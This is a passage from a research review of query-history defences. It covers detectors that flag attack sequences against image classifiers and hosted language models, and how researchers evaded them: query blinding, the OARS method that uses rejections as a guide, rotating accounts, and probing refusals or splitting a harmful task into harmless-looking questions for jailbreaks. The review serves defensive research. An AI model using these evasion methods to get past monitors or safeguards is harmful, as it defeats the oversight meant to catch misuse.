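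These are good reasons to exempt testers, but exempt tests don't show how quickly the company would have noticed them. The exemption may also change which attacks testers look for, since they have no reason to avoid being flagged. Exempt tests could therefore exaggerate the danger from easily detected attacks and leave harder-to-detect ones unexplored.

### Tests with enforcement switched on

A brief search found no jailbreak test from 2025 or 2026 that ran with enforcement switched on, so that the company could slow down or ban the testers as it would ordinary users. The tests discussed here differ mainly in how they limit the attacker:

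| Test | Attempts | Where the model ran | Rate limits, flags or bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PAPILLON* (2024, history) | 100 per request | Mainly downloadable models | Budget counts queries only |
| Anthropic, public challenge (2025) | No stated cap; nearly 900 chats per serious participant | Hosted demo | Anthropic mentions monitoring repeat offenders as a real-world measure |
| *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) | No cap; up to 926 rounds | Downloadable models among the 40 | Budget counts rounds only |
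| *Break Me If You Can* (2026) | 7.9 per success on average | Hosted models among the targets | Budget counts model calls only |
| *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) | Varied, including 10, 20 and 50 per request | Downloadable models | Budget stands for queries and computation |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2026) | 1 to 25 per request; 100 in the repeat test | Downloadable models, run locally | None mentioned |
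| UK AISI (2026) | About 660,000 and 800,000 in total | Hosted | Many flags; accounts exempt from bans |

Anthropic's current bounty may come closest to such a test, because one of its stated aims is to find out whether the company's monitoring detects jailbreaks. It would not measure what happens to the account afterwards. Outsiders may never see the findings, since participants need permission to disclose the jailbreaks, the test questions or details of the classifiers.

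After a test, a company could apply its enforcement rules to the log of testers' queries and flags and estimate at what point it would have closed an ordinary account, without banning any testers. For the UK AISI search, this would replace the researchers' prediction with a number. It would still be an estimate, because a real attacker would change tactics after a warning, and the log doesn't record how.

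## Detecting an attack from its run of queries: image classifiers

Researchers have tested stateful detection most thoroughly on image classifiers. Evasion attacks on classifiers are fully automatic, so a team can run hundreds of them against a detector and count how often it catches them. Chen and colleagues built the first detector of this kind in 2019. Later detectors mostly differ in how they compare images, whose images they compare, or what the service does after a detection.

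### Why an attack sends near-identical images

A computer stores a colour picture as a list of numbers that give the brightness of red, green and blue at each pixel. Chen and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of 60,000 pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 pixels square, so it has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. An attacker might have a photograph of a dog and want a copy that the classifier labels "ship". Each number in the copy must stay within 0.05 of the original, on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness), so a person still sees a dog.

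An attacker who sees only the returned label has to find such a copy by trial and error. The two attacks that Chen and colleagues chose as standard examples both start from a real picture of a ship and move it gradually towards the dog without losing the "ship" label:

- NES (short for natural evolution strategies) sends slightly altered copies of the current picture and uses the labels that come back to estimate which changes are safe. In its standard settings, it makes four variants of the picture and sends 50 copies of each, or 200 queries for every step.
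- The Boundary Attack makes no such estimate. It tries small random moves along the border between "ship" and the other labels, then small moves towards the dog, and keeps those that the classifier still labels "ship".

Either way, the attacker sends long runs of nearly identical pictures, because the steps have to be small and the label of a very different picture would reveal little about the current one. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) found that consecutive attack queries on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were between 20 and 380 times closer together than random pairs of ordinary pictures. A service can therefore look for clusters of near-copies.

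### The 2019 detector

Researchers first looked for patterns in an account's queries to stop model theft, in which someone trains a copy of a model on its replies to many queries. In *PRADA* (2018), Juuti, Szyller and Marchal measured the distances between the pictures an account sent. They found that these distances follow a bell curve in ordinary use, and raised an alarm when an account's distances did not. They reported that the method caught every earlier theft attack with no false positives. According to *D-ADD* (2025), it works well against attacks that mix real and synthetic pictures. Chen and colleagues objected that an attacker could add harmless filler until the distances formed a bell curve again.

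Their own detector looks for clusters instead, and filler doesn't break up a cluster that is already in the store. It handles each new query as follows:

1. A similarity encoder, which is a small neural network, turns the picture into a list of 256 numbers.
2. The detector compares this list with those from the same account's earlier queries, finds the 50 nearest, and averages their distances from the new one.
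3. If the average falls below a set threshold, the detector reports an attack. The service bans the account and can clear its stored queries.
4. Otherwise the list joins the account's store, which keeps queries for a fixed time or up to a fixed number.

The encoder is there because comparing raw pixels is too easy to defeat. If someone shifts a picture slightly to one side, a person sees the same dog, but many of the 3,072 numbers change. Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of pictures to minimise

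‖*e*ᵢ − *e*ₚ‖² + max(0, *m*² − ‖*e*ⱼ − *e*ₙ‖²)

Here *e*ᵢ and *e*ₚ are the encoder's outputs for a picture and an altered copy of it, so the first term pulls near-copies together. The outputs *e*ⱼ and *e*ₙ come from two unrelated pictures, and the second term pushes them apart until the distance between them reaches *m*, which the team set at √10. The service can also store the encoder's outputs instead of the customers' pictures, which saves space and reduces the risk to privacy. The company keeps the encoder secret, since an attacker who had it could check each picture before sending it.

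Averaging over more neighbours let the team set a higher threshold without extra false positives, but they settled on 50 because the benefit levelled off at about that number. A larger number would also have delayed detection, because the detector can't flag an account until it has sent that many queries. An attack that needs 50 queries or fewer therefore goes unnoticed.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training set if somebody sent all of it in random order. Some earlier detectors of altered pictures had allowed a false positive rate of about 5%. Even at 0.1%, a customer who sent all 50,000 training pictures from one account could trigger around 50 false positives, and a single one is enough to get the account banned. Customers with shorter histories would trigger fewer, because fewer stored pictures could match by chance. Chen and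 colleagues accept that a real service may need a lower rate.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The team ran the two standard attacks unchanged, then several versions adapted to the detector. The last column, calculated from their averages, shows how many queries the attacker sent per detection.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
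| Boundary Attack, unchanged | 100% | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |
| NES, unchanged | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| NES with random brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 | 51 |
| NES with a trained disguise | 76% | 13,400 | 97 | 138 |
| Boundary Attack with a trained disguise | 61% | 34,200 | 240 | 143 |
| Hybrid attack using a home-made copy of the classifier | 14% | 8,192 | 82 | 100 |

Since each detection costs an account, an attacker using the unchanged Boundary Attack would need nearly 300 accounts to get one mislabelled picture.

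The detector needs 50 earlier queries before it can act, so the 51 queries per detection in the first three rows are the fewest possible. It caught these attacks that quickly each time they resumed with an empty store. For attacks like these, the number of accounts needed is the total number of queries divided by 51. An attack that used fewer queries in total would need proportionally fewer accounts, even if the detector caught it just as quickly.

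The adapted attacks use query blinding, Chen and colleagues' term for altering each picture before sending it so that it no longer resembles the previous ones but still gets a useful label. Simple changes such as rotation and added noise usually made the attack fail, and the attacks that succeeded still triggered more than 100 detections on average. The most effective changes came from a neural network that the team trained for the purpose. They cut detections of the NES attack to 97, while a simpler detector comparing raw pixels would have caught the same attack only 12 times.

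Even 97 accounts is probably an underestimate, because the averages cover only successful runs. About a quarter of the runs with this disguise failed, and an attacker would lose accounts on those too. If a failed run used up as many accounts as a successful one, the attacker would need about 128 accounts per success. The hybrid attack's count of 82 is lower, but on the same assumption it would need nearly 600, and its goal was easier because it didn't aim for a randomly chosen label.

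These results apply to a classifier that returns only a label. When the team let the classifier also return its confidence in each label, they found a way for NES to succeed against the detector. The detector also protects only against an attacker who wants a particular picture mislabelled. An attacker who would accept any mistake could send ordinary pictures and expect one to be mislabelled after about 13, because the classifier was right only 92% of the time.

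### The cost of avoiding detection on one account

Chen and colleagues also estimated what it would take to finish the attack on a single account without ever triggering the detector. They gave the attacker a large advantage by assuming a warning before each query that would lead to a detection. The attacker can then wait or send filler until the service has deleted the earlier queries from its store. How long the attacker must wait, or how much filler they must send, depends on how the service decides what to delete.

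Suppose the service keeps each query for 100 hours. The best adapted attack would trigger 97 detections, so the attacker would have to wait 100 hours 97 times, or more than 13 months in total, for one picture. Storing the queries costs the service very little. Google's image service allowed 1,800 queries a minute at the time, and a customer who queried at that rate for 100 hours would fill about 5.5 gigabytes with encoded pictures. At Google's prices, storing them would cost at most $0.14 a month, and far less for most other customers.

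If the service instead keeps an account's last 10,000 queries, however old they are, the attacker no longer has to wait, but has to send 10,000 unrelated pictures before each of the 97 detections to push the old queries out. That takes about 970,000 queries, which would cost about $1,500 at Google's price of $1.50 per 1,000, compared with about $20 for the best attack on an undefended classifier. The attack would still take only nine hours at the maximum rate, so this kind of store mainly makes the attack more expensive, while the other kind makes it slower. A company could increase either effect by keeping more history.

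Both estimates assume the attacker has only one account. Someone with 98 accounts could switch to a new one just before each detection, and would need neither the 13 months nor the filler. The filler costs about $15 for each detection avoided, so an attacker who can buy accounts for less would save money by doing so. The price of an account therefore limits how much a per-account store can cost an attacker, however much history the company keeps.

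The content of the pictures may also draw attention to an attacker. An attack on a nudity filter, for example, will send many pictures that the filter flags as nudity. Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned existing attacks to reduce these flagged queries to a few hundred. Eykholt and colleagues think even that many are enough to alert the people running the service. Chen and colleagues leave these flags out of their count of detections, so the count may understate the risk to an account on a service that also acts on them.

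### Blacklight's shared store

Li and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker controls many accounts and internet addresses, and switches to another whenever the service blocks one. They cite studies showing that online attackers often do this. If new accounts cost almost nothing, blocking 97 or even 288 of them does little to stop an attack. Their detector, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with recent queries from every account.

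This takes much more computation. Li and colleagues found that comparing one ImageNet picture directly with a million earlier ones took 23 minutes on a server, and a busy service may receive millions of pictures a day. The 2019 detector compares short encoded lists instead, but its search still takes longer as the store grows. Blacklight reduces each picture to a fingerprint that a computer can look up almost instantly:

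1. It rounds the brightness numbers into bands 50 wide, on a scale from 0 to 255, so that very small changes usually disappear.
2. It lays the numbers out in one long row and takes every stretch of 20 neighbouring numbers. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,053 such stretches, which overlap.
3. It combines each stretch with a secret random value and runs the result through a hash function, which produces a code that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original numbers.
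4. It keeps the 50 codes that rank highest in numerical order. These form the fingerprint.
5. It flags the picture if more than 25 of the 50 codes match those of any one stored fingerprint.

Near-copies have similar fingerprints because a change to one brightness number affects only the 20 or so stretches that contain it. Most of the 3,053 codes stay the same, including most of the top 50. Without the secret value, an attacker can't predict which parts of a picture the fingerprint will include. The search is fast because the computer looks up the 50 codes directly instead of going through every stored picture. Blacklight could check a query against 100,000 earlier ones in a few milliseconds, and a million fingerprints take about two gigabytes. The service empties the store periodically, for example once a day, and picks a new secret value.

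### Rejecting queries instead of banning accounts

When Blacklight flags a query, the service refuses to classify that picture but takes no action against the account. Li and colleagues decided against bans because an attacker with many accounts would carry on, and because wrongly banning a user does much more harm than wrongly rejecting a query. They also considered sending attackers misleading answers, but this would take more computation, and the service would have to avoid ever giving them a correct answer by accident.

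Rejecting flagged queries stops an attack only if the detector catches nearly all of the attacker's queries, whereas a ban needs only one detection. The 2019 detector caught less than 2% of attack queries in Li and colleagues' tests, which fits its rate of one detection for every 51 queries. If the service just rejected those queries, the attacker would still get 50 useful answers for each refusal. Blacklight doesn't clear its store after a detection, so it can keep flagging near-copies. On CIFAR-10 it caught over 96% of the queries in four of the five attacks tested, and 69% in the Boundary Attack, whose early queries are less alike.

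Blacklight also detected attacks sooner, usually within two to seven queries, although it took between 19 and 48 to detect the Boundary Attack. To estimate how well it would detect more efficient attacks, Li and colleagues kept only a small sample of the queries from each recorded attack. With 50 queries left, Blacklight detected at least 89% of each type of attack. With ten left, it detected between 31% and 100%, depending on the type.

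They then ran the five attacks against four classifiers, with 50 or 100 starting pictures for each combination and a limit of 100,000 queries. None of the attacks succeeded when Blacklight rejected the queries it flagged. Against the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10, attackers who continued after each detection succeeded between 78% and 100% of the time. That comparison leaves out the price of accounts. At $5 per account, the 288 detections of the unchanged Boundary Attack would cost the attacker $1,440, and the older detector would look much better.

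Some attacks that never succeeded against Blacklight also had low success rates without it. With no defence, the label-only version of NES finished fewer than half its runs within 100,000 queries on three of the four classifiers. Blacklight's result is more convincing for attacks that normally finish quickly, such as HopSkipJump, which needed a median of only 957 queries on CIFAR-10 without a defence but failed every time against Blacklight.

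Because the store empties regularly, an attacker could stop after each rejection and resume after the next reset. Li and colleagues simulated this on CIFAR-10. The fastest attack, HopSkipJump, needed an average of 1,092 resets, or about three years if the service resets the store once a day. The Boundary Attack needed 2,285, or more than six years. Extra accounts don't shorten the wait, since they all share one store. With hourly resets, the three years would shrink to about six weeks. The attacker could also work on many unrelated pictures at once, since their fingerprints wouldn't match each other.

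The estimate assumes that the attacker keeps sending queries that Blacklight can recognise. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later got past Blacklight with attacks that used its rejections as a guide.

### Whose queries to compare

Later detectors combine the same choices in different ways. PIHA, by Choi, Shin and Choi (2023), keeps Blacklight's shared store and also rejects the queries it flags, but it uses a perceptual hash, a code designed to be similar for pictures that look similar. Feng and colleagues say that PIHA filters out fine detail, converts the colours to another format, and computes codes from the patterns in small blocks of the picture. They also describe IIoT-SDA, which applies the idea to malware by turning a program's code into a grid of numbers.

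| Detector | Queries compared | What it looks for | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA (2018) | One account's | Distances that don't follow a bell curve | Alarm |
| Chen and colleagues (2019) | One account's | Small average distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries | Ban |
| Blacklight (2020) | All accounts' | More than 25 of 50 codes in common | Rejection |
| IIoT-SDA | One account's | Small average distance to the 11 nearest earlier queries | Rejection |
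| PIHA (2023) | All accounts' | Similar perceptual hashes | Rejection |

IIoT-SDA's combination of a per-account store and query rejection looks weak against an attacker with several accounts. Switching accounts leaves the old queries behind, and a rejected query doesn't put the account at risk. A per-account store makes more sense with bans, which force the attacker to keep finding new accounts. Even then, *The Adaptive Arms Race* (2023) points out that the service must be able to link queries to identifiable people, and that those people mustn't cooperate much.

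A shared store has a different weakness, because strangers sometimes send the same picture. If two customers uploaded the same logo or popular joke, the fingerprints would be identical and the service would reject the later query. With a shared store, rejecting queries is safer than banning accounts, because a ban could fall on a customer who had never sent a suspicious query. Li and colleagues measured Blacklight's false-positive rate at below 0.1%, but on research collections made up mostly of distinct pictures.

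Ordinary use can also produce near-copies. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, tested Blacklight on a mixture of attack queries and 7,000 harmless pictures. These included 2,000 stills from security cameras, which look much alike because a fixed camera films the same background all day. With its recommended settings, Blacklight's average false-positive rate was 31% on CIFAR-10 and 42% on ImageNet, and most of the errors involved camera stills. Few services would receive such a high proportion of camera footage, but a service that specialised in analysing it would reject many of its customers' pictures if it used Blacklight.

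Adjusting the settings doesn't remove the problem. When Lee and colleagues tuned Blacklight to avoid false positives, it caught only 67% of attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 54% on ImageNet. Li and colleagues lowered the number of matching codes needed from 25 to 15, which caught more of the attacks that were allowed larger changes to the picture but raised the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 from about zero to 0.74%. At that rate, a service that receives a million pictures a day would wrongly reject 7,400 of them. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived mathematical limits on how much a broad class of these detectors can catch at a given false-positive rate.

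More recent detectors also use the order of the queries. In an attack, each picture depends on the replies to earlier ones, so the classifier's confidence in its original label tends to drift as the attack proceeds. Lee and colleagues found no such trend in camera stills, which may look just as similar to one another. Their detector collects runs of similar queries and tests each run for a trend. It caught nearly all attack queries in their tests, with an average false-positive rate of zero on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. A run must contain at least 15 similar queries before the test begins. On average, the detector needed about 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, many more than Blacklight usually needs.

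*Mind the Gap* (Park, McLaughlin and Alouani, 2025) likewise compares the changes an attacker makes from one query to the next. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a detector that records how queries relate to one another as a network, so it can pick out a sequence even if the attacker pauses for long periods. But a service can't keep all that history in memory, so its designers still have to decide which older queries to drop.

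## How the image-classifier detectors were circumvented

Stateful detectors for image classifiers look for near-identical pictures. Researchers first tried to evade them by randomly altering each picture, but this usually disrupted the attack as well. In 2023 a team succeeded by using the detectors' rejections to work out how different two pictures had to be to avoid detection.

### Disguising each query

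In query blinding, the attacker uses a blinding function to change the picture *x* into a disguised version *x*′ before sending it, then uses a revealing function to estimate from the label of *x*′ the label *x* would have received. In the simplest versions Chen and colleagues tried, the blinding function rotated the picture slightly or brightened it, and the attacker assumed the label would stay the same.

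Disguising a picture, for example by brightening it slightly, usually doesn't change its label. But attacks such as NES measure how tiny changes to a picture affect its label, and a disguise adds a larger random change on top of them. Against the same detector, NES succeeded in 7% of runs with rotated pictures and in none with one kind of added noise. Changing the brightness was the best of the simple disguises, with a success rate of 55% for NES but only 2% for the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack sets its step size from earlier results, and the disguise caused it to take steps too small to make progress.

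Roughly doubling the size of the brightness changes used as a disguise didn't help either. NES succeeded less often, and the detector caught it 481 times per success instead of 264. The larger changes made the attack less precise, so it needed more queries, which gave the detector more chances to catch it.

Feng and colleagues found much the same with Blacklight, the detector that compares each picture with recent queries from all users. They disguised pictures with small random rotations, shifts and zooms, and five of the six attacks they tried almost never succeeded. The exception, the Square Attack, changes square patches of a picture. It succeeded in 14% to 33% of runs, after about two queries on average, so it finished before Blacklight had many queries to compare.

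Disguises sometimes work better than these results suggest. *Query Provenance Analysis* reports that the disguised Boundary Attack succeeded against Blacklight in 96% of runs on a dataset of celebrity faces, although the average across all attacks and datasets was below 8%. Feng and colleagues recorded 0% for the same combination, but they ended each disguised run at the first rejection, which may explain some of the gap.

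### What an attacker learns from a rejection

Blacklight and PIHA reject only pictures that resemble earlier ones, so an attacker can send two pictures and find out whether the detector counts them as similar. Feng and colleagues used this to build an attack method called OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling). In this field, an oracle is any reliable source of such information.

OARS first uses binary search to find roughly the smallest change that the detector lets through. The attacker then runs an ordinary attack with changes of about that size, replacing any rejected query with a new random one. Because the changes are no larger than necessary, the returned labels are still useful. The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses, or whether it uses one at all.

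Feng and colleagues applied OARS to six existing attacks and ran each on 100 samples, with the detector on throughout and a limit of 100,000 queries per sample. Three of the four datasets contained images, including the celebrity faces, and the fourth contained malware. The ranges in the table run from the least to the most successful of the six attacks.

| Detector | Collection | Success of unmodified attacks | Success with OARS | Average queries for the most successful OARS attack |
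|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% | 1,540 |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% | 10,551 |
| Blacklight | Celebrity faces | 0% | 73–100% | 7,719 |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% | 191 |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% | 1,892 |
| PIHA | Celebrity faces | 0–39% | 70–100% | 175 to 6,984 (three attacks tied) |
| IIoT-SDA | Malware | 0–91% | 30–100% | 615 to 985 (three attacks tied) |

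The rise in attack success from 0% to nearly 100% is clearest for Blacklight. Even without modification, the SurFree attack already beat IIoT-SDA 91% of the time.

The unmodified attacks were also at a disadvantage because Feng and colleagues stopped each run at the first rejection. When they let SurFree retry after a rejection, without first learning what would get past the detector, it succeeded against Blacklight in 79% of runs on CIFAR-10. The three attacks that aimed for a particular wrong label gained nothing from retrying alone and needed the full method.

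The hardest task was to get a particular wrong label from a service that returns labels but no confidence scores. On ImageNet, with Blacklight running, the two attacks that tried this succeeded half the time and needed about 28,000 and 38,000 queries. Even so, Feng and colleagues estimated that a detector added at most about $18 per picture to the cost of an attack, at prices of $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. For NES on CIFAR-10, the added cost was under a dollar because the attack took about 1,500 queries instead of 900.

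Those figures include no penalty for rejected queries, because none of these three detectors acts on the account. *Query Provenance Analysis* describes one OARS run on ImageNet that took 3,075 queries to get past Blacklight. Blacklight accepted 97.4% of them and rejected about 80. A service that closed accounts after a few rejections would have forced the attacker to find replacement accounts during the run, but it would also have closed the accounts of customers who happened to send similar pictures.

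Feng and colleagues didn't need OARS to beat the fourth detector, the one from 2019 that bans accounts. They ran ordinary attacks, changed accounts after each ban, and succeeded in 98% to 100% of runs with 2 to 21 accounts. The total includes an extra account for checking whether the service bans users and whether it compares queries across accounts.

Chen and colleagues' best attack had needed 97 accounts. The drop comes partly from newer attacks that use fewer queries, such as SurFree, which needed three accounts, and partly from easier conditions. Feng and colleagues let the Boundary Attack aim for any wrong label and gave NES the confidence scores, whereas Chen and colleagues had required attacks to produce a randomly chosen label and returned no scores.

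### What an attacker learns from a ban

The 2019 detector keeps its picture-comparison network secret, and customers can't ask it whether two pictures match. An attacker can learn about the network only from when the service closes an account. Chen and colleagues calculated how many bits of information this gives an attacker, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

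The detector can't act until an account has 50 earlier queries, so the attacker has to spend 50 on each new account. Suppose each later picture has a probability *p* of triggering the ban. The number of pictures the attacker gets to send before the ban then carries, on average,

[−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)] / *p* bits.

For *p* = 1/18 this comes to about 5.6 bits, and the account lasts 50 + 18 = 68 queries on average. Chen and colleagues chose 1/18 because it gives the most information per query. An attacker who was short of accounts but not of queries could get more information from each account with a smaller *p*. With *p* = 1/1,000, the same formula gives about 11 bits for about 1,050 queries. Each extra bit requires roughly twice as many queries after the first 50.

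A rejection can reveal up to one bit, and the attacker keeps the account. An attacker could therefore get up to 1,000 bits from 1,000 queries to a service that only rejects queries. Getting that much from a service that bans accounts would take nearly 180 accounts, at 5.6 bits per ban.

Chen and colleagues thought an attacker would need thousands of accounts, because making a working copy of the secret network usually takes tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. That estimate looks too high given OARS, which only has to find a few distances rather than copy the detector, so far fewer bits may be enough.

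A service can reveal less by delaying the ban. Chen and colleagues suggest closing an account only when its number of queries reaches the next power of two. If nobody sends more than 2²⁰ queries (about a million), a ban can happen at only 21 possible moments, so each ban reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. But an attacker may then get up to twice as many queries from each account and need only half as many accounts.

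A schedule with smaller gaps, each 10% longer than the last, reduces the extra queries to 10%. The best attack would then need about 88 accounts instead of 97, and each ban would reveal at most 6.7 bits. That ceiling applies to any strategy, so it is higher than the 5.6 bits that an immediate ban reveals on average under one strategy. The ceiling for an immediate ban would be about 20 bits, again assuming a million queries.

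A rejection is harder to hide, because the service must either return the label or withhold it. Feng and colleagues considered a detector that answers suspicious queries with random labels, but they expected an attacker to recognise the random answers from their pattern. A random label could also give the attacker a successful misclassification without any change to the image, for example if a dog picture submitted a second time came back as "ship".

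### Changing the detector's settings

Feng and colleagues also tested whether a defender could stop OARS by adjusting Blacklight. They tried the following changes on CIFAR-10:

- Counting less similar pictures as matches raised the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, measured on about a million pictures. Every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, because OARS automatically moved to larger changes.
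- Four other combinations of Blacklight's internal settings, adjusted to keep the false-positive rate at 0.2%, left every attack with a success rate of about 80% or more.
- Two widely used picture fingerprints, one of them from Facebook, did no better than Blacklight's own. NES with OARS succeeded 99% and 96% of the time.
- Running Blacklight and PIHA together brought the success rates down to between 63% and 95%. The two detectors would also reject more harmless pictures between them.

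Attackers can exploit weaknesses in Blacklight with much less probing. Lee and colleagues evaded it by altering scattered pixels, which disrupted its fingerprints but kept the image useful to the attack. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes another attack that evades Blacklight by adding randomness to the attack's queries, while Blacklight detected rival attacks 95% to 100% of the time.

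### The trade-off between detection and false positives

The rise in false positives from 0.2% to 0.9% raises the question of how good such a detector could ever be. The same six researchers took it up in a separate paper, where Hooda and colleagues proved an upper limit on the share of attack queries that a detector can catch at a given false-positive rate. They describe the detector and its inputs as follows:

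- The detector turns a picture *x* into features *H*(*x*). It flags a new picture if its features lie within a distance τ of those of an earlier picture.
- The false-positive rate α_fp is the probability that the detector matches two unrelated natural pictures *x*₁ and *x*₂.
- An attack query is a natural picture plus random noise δ. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation β, separately for each number in the picture.
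- The detection rate α_det is the probability that the detector matches *x* with *x* + δ.
- *M* is the average distance between two natural pictures.

They also assume that features roughly preserve distance. There are constants *K*_L and *K*_U such that, for any two pictures,

*K*_L‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖ ≤ ‖*H*(*x*₁) − *H*(*x*₂)‖ ≤ *K*_U‖*x*₁ − *x*₂‖.

The proof has two steps. If the detector rarely matches unrelated pictures, τ can't be very large compared with the typical distance between their features. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can greatly exceed its average, gives τ ≤ *K*_U*M* / (1 − α_fp). And the detector can match *x* with *x* + δ only if the noise is no longer than τ / *K*_L. Together these give

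α_det ≤ Pr[ ‖δ‖ ≤ (*K*_U / *K*_L) × *M* / (1 − α_fp) ].

Hooda and colleagues express the right-hand side using gamma functions, which describe the length of this kind of noise. A lower false-positive rate or a larger β lowers the limit on detection.

The limit is loose. The distance on the right is never smaller than *M*, so the limit falls well below 100% only when the noise is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. Queries in ordinary attacks differ by much less because, as Li and colleagues point out, an attack has to end with a picture very similar to the original. The theorem therefore does not rule out a nearly perfect detector for those attacks, and it constrains detectors only when attackers make much larger changes.

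Some of the assumptions are also generous. The false-positive rate covers a single pair of pictures, but a real service compares each new picture with a whole store of them, so accidental matches are more likely. Blacklight and PIHA use codes that can jump when a picture changes slightly, so the detectors don't strictly meet the condition on distances, and the researchers had to estimate the two constants from data.

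Their experiments are better evidence of how severe the trade-off is. They measured false positives mostly on a million pictures from each of two collections, and detection on 100 pictures with added noise. Whenever they changed the threshold to catch more attack queries, the detector also flagged more harmless pictures, and larger noise made the trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both detectors did poorly when β was above 0.01.

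Larger noise also hurts the attacker. When Hooda and colleagues added more noise to the queries they used to estimate which way to change a picture, the estimates were less accurate and moved the classifier less towards a mistake. A detector that forces attackers to use larger noise can therefore slow them down even if it misses most of their queries.

### Detectors that look at the sequence

Later detectors try to catch OARS by examining many queries together. An attacker can keep each picture just far enough from its nearest neighbour to avoid a match, but the pictures as a group are still much more alike than those ordinary customers send.

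The detector in *Query Provenance Analysis* links each new picture to the most similar earlier one. In an attack the links form a tree, because the attacker sends a cluster of variants, moves a step and sends another cluster. Ordinary pictures mostly stay unconnected or form loose groups. The detector scores how tightly each group of linked pictures is connected, and a small neural network then checks the group's shape to remove false positives. In one run with OARS, no single picture was similar enough to an earlier one to trigger an alarm, but the detector still detected the sequence, and the attack stalled after 614 queries.

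Across six attacks and four picture collections, OARS succeeded in 4% of runs against this detector, compared with 78% against Blacklight and 88% against PIHA. The detector wrongly flagged 0.23% of frames from ordinary video clips, while Blacklight flagged 32%. It needs about 20 queries to recognise an attack, so very quick attacks can go undetected. The Square Attack on CIFAR-10, which sometimes finished within ten queries, had the highest success rate, at 20%.

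OARS received this detector's verdict on every query, so the test included an attacker who adapts. But OARS adapts mainly by changing the distance between pictures, and a detector that looks at the shape of the sequence may need a different kind of attack. *Query Provenance Analysis* only argues that such attacks would fail. It estimates that an attacker who stopped after each detection and waited for the store to empty would need 333 days for one picture, assuming an average attack length of 6,721 queries and about 20 queries a day, the number the detector needs to recognise an attack. One of the shorter attacks would finish much sooner.

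*AdvQDet* (2024) reports stronger results for a detector that adapts a large pretrained image model to compare pictures. OARS never succeeded against it, and the detector caught each of the six attacks within three queries on average. The tests also covered attackers who knew which image model the detector used and others who knew every detail of the detector.

Lee and colleagues (June 2026) built a detector that first collects runs of similar pictures, then looks for a trend in the classifier's confidence. They tested only the first stage against OARS, using 20 pictures from each of two collections, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. To get past that stage, OARS had to use changes about twice as large as it needed for Blacklight.

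That 0% is less impressive than it looks, because their OARS attacks also scored 0% against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. Their versions needed 20,000 to 35,000 queries even without a defence, so the cap of 50,000 left little room for extra queries. They also did not test an attacker who deliberately hides the trend in confidence, for example by mixing in similar pictures in random order. Park and colleagues' 2025 detector also relies on the order of the queries and might face the same tactic.

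### From pictures to text

Feng and colleagues also tested OARS on text, using an existing attack called TextFooler that makes a classifier mislabel a passage by replacing important words with synonyms. On 100 film reviews, TextFooler always succeeded without a defence but never against a text version of Blacklight. Adding a version of OARS that adjusted how many words to change raised the success rate against Blacklight to 78%, with a fifth of the words changed on average. Rejections can therefore help an attacker with text as well, although the experiment used one classifier and a small sample.

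A hosted language model gives similar feedback when it refuses one wording of a request and answers another. If refusal is the only consequence, a jailbreaker can keep testing where the limit lies. Bans would make this harder, as in the image case, because the attacker learns little from each ban and has to replace the account.

The resemblance between queries carries over less well to jailbreaks. An image attack has to stay close to its original picture, but a jailbreak prompt can take any form that gets an answer to the harmful request. One attempt might be a short story and the next a question in another language, with no words in common. An automated search that alters a prompt a few characters at a time would still leave a cluster of near-copies, but a person or a language model that rewrites the whole prompt after each refusal would not.

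Hooda and colleagues' theorem has no direct equivalent for such rewriting either, since a new wording isn't the old one plus random noise. The order of the queries may be a better clue, because a jailbreaker who learns from refusals bases each prompt on earlier replies. Scores from the company's own classifiers might therefore drift over a series of attempts even when the wording changes completely.

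## Query-history detection for language models

Someone who repeatedly tries to jailbreak a hosted model leaves a history of text queries that could expose them. They may reword the same request after each refusal, set off a dozen flags in a few minutes, or ask a series of harmless-looking questions whose answers together complete a harmful task.

Reworded prompts and bursts of flags are signs of retries, and a company can notice some retries just by counting flags. A decomposition attack may not involve any failed attempts, so a detector has to work out what the separate requests are for.

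Researchers have concentrated on decomposition. Most of what they have learned about retries is a by-product of those studies.

### An attacker with two models

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a company could catch decomposition attacks by judging users instead of single queries. One of its examples is the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to press reports, he asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but not how to build a bomb.

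The attacker in the study has a weak model, downloaded and running at home, that will answer anything but doesn't know enough to help. The hosted model knows enough but refuses harmful requests. The attacker therefore has the weak model break a harmful question into innocent-looking ones, puts these to the hosted model, and has the weak model work out the answer from the replies. Brown and colleagues call the attacker's gain misuse uplift:

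uplift = share of harmful tasks completed with the hosted model's help − share the weak model completes alone

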